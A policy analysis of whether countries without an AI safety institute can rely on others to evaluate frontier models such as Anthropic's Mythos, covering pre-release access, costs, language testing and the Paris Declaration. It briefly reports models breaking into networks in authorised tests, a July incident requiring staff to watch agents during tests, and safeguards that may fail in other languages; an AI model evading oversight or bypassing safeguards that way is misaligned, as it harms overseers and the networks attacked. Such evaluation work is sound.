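A government without an institute may lack six different things. Other organisations can supply some of them, usually with a delay:

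| Missing part | Published reports | EU AI Office | Allied institutes | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | No | No clear right | Findings only, if the developer allows it | Sometimes, with the developer's consent |
| Staff who can design tests | Methods only | For EU purposes | Advice and tools | For hire |
| Secure computing | No | EU platform planned for the end of 2026 | Unconfirmed | For non-secret work |
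| Secret knowledge of weak points | No | No mandate | Only what allies share | Only with security clearance |
| A voice in shared methods | No | Through the EU's seat | By agreement | No |
| Emergency advice | Days to weeks late | No duty to answer | Probably the quickest | With a contract in place |

Access before release is the hardest to replace, because every substitute also depends on the developer. According to LaCasse, a Commission spokesperson said in May that the EU would ensure access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began in August. ENISA got access in September after negotiations, and the Commission is not known to have used its powers to secure it. METR, a private American non-profit that measures the length of software tasks a model can complete, was quicker and already had a result for Mythos Preview when UK AISI published its second round. A government could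 pay such an evaluator to answer its questions, but any work on an unreleased model would need the developer's consent.

Hired evaluators can also make up for some of the missing staff, and the UK's AI Security Institute says it has been releasing parts of its evaluation software since June. But software does not stay useful for long without people to develop it. A country that copied the British tests in spring would already have needed harder ones, because by May Mythos Preview could complete all six of the institute's longest hacking tasks on every attempt. Each of those tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. In February, the institute estimated that the length of task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models have improved faster than that trend.

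After ENISA's long talks over secure access, the Commission and its Joint Research Centre plan to have a secure testing platform by the end of 2026, according to Techzine. It is unconfirmed whether national agencies will be able to use it. Testers need little computing power of their own for a closed model, because it runs on the developer's machines, but they have to run an open model themselves. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Epoch AI figures in Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026), though a small team would need only a tiny part of the rest.

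No outsider can fully replace secret knowledge of a country's weak points. The NSA and US Cyber Command tested Mythos 5 on their own classified systems in an authorised exercise. VPNCentral's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Reportedly Broke Into NSA Classified Systems During Test*, citing The Economist, reports that Senator Mark Warner said their commander had told him the model broke into almost all of them within hours. No foreign institute could have told the American government this, and the American government is unlikely to publish the details. But an intelligence agency ran the test rather than CAISI, and a Swedish or Dutch government with access to the model could also give the job to an existing agency.

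States without a testing body have little say in what the shared tests measure. UK AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed in May to work together on good evaluation practice and share research findings. Norway has a more general statement of intent with Britain. EU members can try to influence the methods through the EU's seat in the international network. New Zealand is not a member of the network but can follow published methods.

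Timing matters most for emergency advice. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in April that the government had already acted on the institute's findings, according to The Decoder. In the Netherlands, two members of parliament asked about Mythos on 24 April and wanted answers before a meeting on 20 May. The cabinet did not reply until 1 June because it had not received all the information in time. A parliamentary answer is slower than a private briefing, so the delay is weak evidence of how quickly Dutch ministers themselves got advice. New Zealand could at least turn to its intelligence partners. The heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint warning on 23 June, eleven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos (New Zealand's NCSC, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, 2026).

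### What a small team would cost

Suppose a country hires 15 people to test frontier models. Sweden's proposed €2.6 million a year would have paid for about twenty specialists, or €130,000 each including the employer's costs. The high estimate uses €250,000 each to attract people who have worked at a developer, though even that might not be enough for the best of them.

The computing estimate is based on a team that tests ten models a year, as UK AISI did, with ten attempts of 100 million tokens on each of two ranges, or 20 billion tokens in total. Prices differ widely between models, so the table uses an assumed price of €10 per million tokens for the low estimate and €100 for the high one. The facilities figures are also assumptions, with the low one for rooms inside an existing agency and the high one for separate premises with isolated servers.

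| Yearly cost for 15 people | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | €1.95 million | €3.75 million |
| Use of models | €0.2 million | €2 million |
| Secure rooms and servers | €0.5 million | €3 million |
| Total | €2.65 million | €8.75 million |

Published budgets fall in a similar range. The low total is close to the Swedish proposal and to the extra money for AI safety in Norway's 2027 budget. The Canadian institute's budget is roughly €6 million a year, and the American one started with roughly €9 million. Fifteen people would cost about €11 million at the British institute's spending per technical employee, but its budget also covers grants and administration.

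A team that limits tokens to save money may report that a model cannot break into a network when it could have done so with more tokens. In the British tests, Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute expected it to do still better with more. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, cites Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders will have to spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers spend exploiting them.

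With this budget, the team could use the free British software to test commercially available models and open models. It could build one mock network resembling that of a national hospital or water company, and check whether a model's safeguards hold in the national language. It could also explain foreign results to ministers.

The team could not test every important release, or build several defended networks with people watching for intruders. Studying biological risks would require outside scientists and perhaps a laboratory. Research on loss of control alone would occupy most of the team, and some staff would have to watch the agents during tests, as the British incident of July showed. The money also would not buy access to a model before its release.

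### The case that little is lost

UK AISI made its results free to read six days after Anthropic announced the model. Based on them, it recommended regular updates, access controls, secure configuration and thorough logging. Ireland's agency had given much the same advice without testing anything.

*Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (4 June 2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), tells public bodies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected". New Zealand adapted this text from Australian advice. Australia had announced an AI safety institute and was about to receive Mythos, yet its officials also thought that the basics mattered more. This is good evidence that most public bodies can defend themselves without a frontier model. Some parts of government may still need one, and the NCSC itself accepted access that same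 month to improve its understanding of the threat.

The Dutch cabinet made a broader argument on 1 June in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd* (van Weel and Aerts, 2026). It said independent research showed that finding software flaws often does not require a frontier model, and that the gap between the best models and the rest might be smaller than the publicity suggested. The ministers also did not want the government to depend on a foreign supplier that sets the terms. The US export order eleven days later confirmed that concern.

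Their point about the gap is weaker. The letter does not name the research, and the British tests found large differences between models in carrying out a long attack, which is a different skill from finding a single flaw. In August Aerdts (2026) repeated the argument but conceded that companies without frontier models might in time be less able to find and repair flaws themselves. The June letter also said that ministries were already studying an independent institute modelled on Britain's, so the cabinet evidently did not think its case against using Mythos settled whether an institute was needed.

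The record of access also supports the sceptics. Canada, Japan and South Korea have institutes, but organisations there joined Project Glasswing only in June, in the same round as New Zealand's cyber centre. ENISA got access with the Commission's backing and without an institute. A new team of 15 would probably also have waited until June, and might not have got access at all.

A small institute therefore looks like a poor investment if its only purpose is early access to models. Its value depends on what its team could learn from a model after its public release.

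### National systems and languages

The British did not build The Last Ones as a copy of a Finnish hospital's network. Even if they publish their results promptly, a Finnish minister cannot learn from those results whether an AI model could shut down such a network.

Much of the world uses the same operating systems and browsers, so a flaw that Mythos finds in one country usually exists in the others too. Organisations do differ in how they put their software together, but commercial security firms already test these setups, and an existing cyber agency with ordinary access to a model could do the same.

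Language testing is a stronger reason to have a dedicated team. In June UK AISI published a benchmark that tests, in five languages, whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The EU alone has 24 official languages. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Latvian, or be more persuasive in one language than in another, and a cyber agency has little reason to check for such differences. Testing for them is fairly cheap and doesn't require an unreleased model.

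Results from abroad may also stop coming. On 16 November, the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group argued in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* that Europe must expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the developers and of non-European actors. Their demand concerned Europe as a whole, and a stronger EU AI Office would meet much of it, but Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand would still need their own arrangements.

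### What the Paris Declaration offers

The leaders of Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, none of which had an institute, signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026. The leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Sierra Leone also signed, as did nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The list published by the Dutch foreign ministry includes neither the United States nor Google.

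The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. The framework is meant to cover loss of control, cyber attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarks and results.

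This would be useful to a country with few testers of its own. If British and Japanese results came in the same format, an official in Helsinki could compare them without knowing how each institute works. Norway's KI Norge could use the protocols to repeat a test in Norwegian. But the declaration sets no date, budget or host for the repository, and it does not define "non-sensitive". A government would withhold results that show how a model breaks into a power company's network.

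The declaration gives the international network a role in making methods and results accessible to more countries, but none of the three belongs to the network in its own right. They can now cite the declaration when they ask to help draft the common framework, though it doesn't guarantee them a place.

The developers' promises add little early access to models. The developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", consistent with existing practices and arrangements, so one that has never given Finland an unreleased model does not have to start. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and see value in sharing timely information about serious incidents, but they agree only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. For a government without testers, a reliable warning system might be more useful than the repository. If one had existed in April, the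 cyber agencies in Dublin and Bonn might have received the British findings before the public did.

### Evidence that would show a changed decision

No public record shows that a government made a worse decision about Mythos because it lacked an institute. Governments with and without the model told organisations to do much the same things. They may have acted differently in private, and Narayan's remark suggests that Britain acted on its test results. If the British government disclosed what it did and when, one could check whether Ireland or the Netherlands took the same step later or not at all.

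The documents would have to show that ministers faced a real choice, that they lacked a particular fact that testers elsewhere already had, and that this fact would have changed their decision. A briefing in which officials tell a minister they can't judge how dangerous a model is would establish only the second point. A decision reversed as soon as a foreign test appeared would be much better evidence.

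A team could still test the Dutch cabinet's advice of 1 June by giving Mythos 5 and a good open model the same Dutch government software, with equal tools and spending, and counting the serious flaws each finds. If the open model found nearly as many as Mythos 5, the cabinet was right to be reluctant and lost nothing by not having testers. If it missed most of the flaws Mythos 5 found, the Netherlands turned down a useful defence because nobody had checked. The team would need permission to use Mythos 5 for this.

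New Zealand may produce the first documents of this kind. *Mythos/Fable Revocation Response*, a request by Marcus, asks the country's signals intelligence agency for any risk assessments and ministerial briefings on losing access to the two Anthropic models in June. It is unconfirmed whether the agency has released any. If ministers received an assessment, it should show whether officials could say what the country had lost, or had to ask Anthropic and allied governments.
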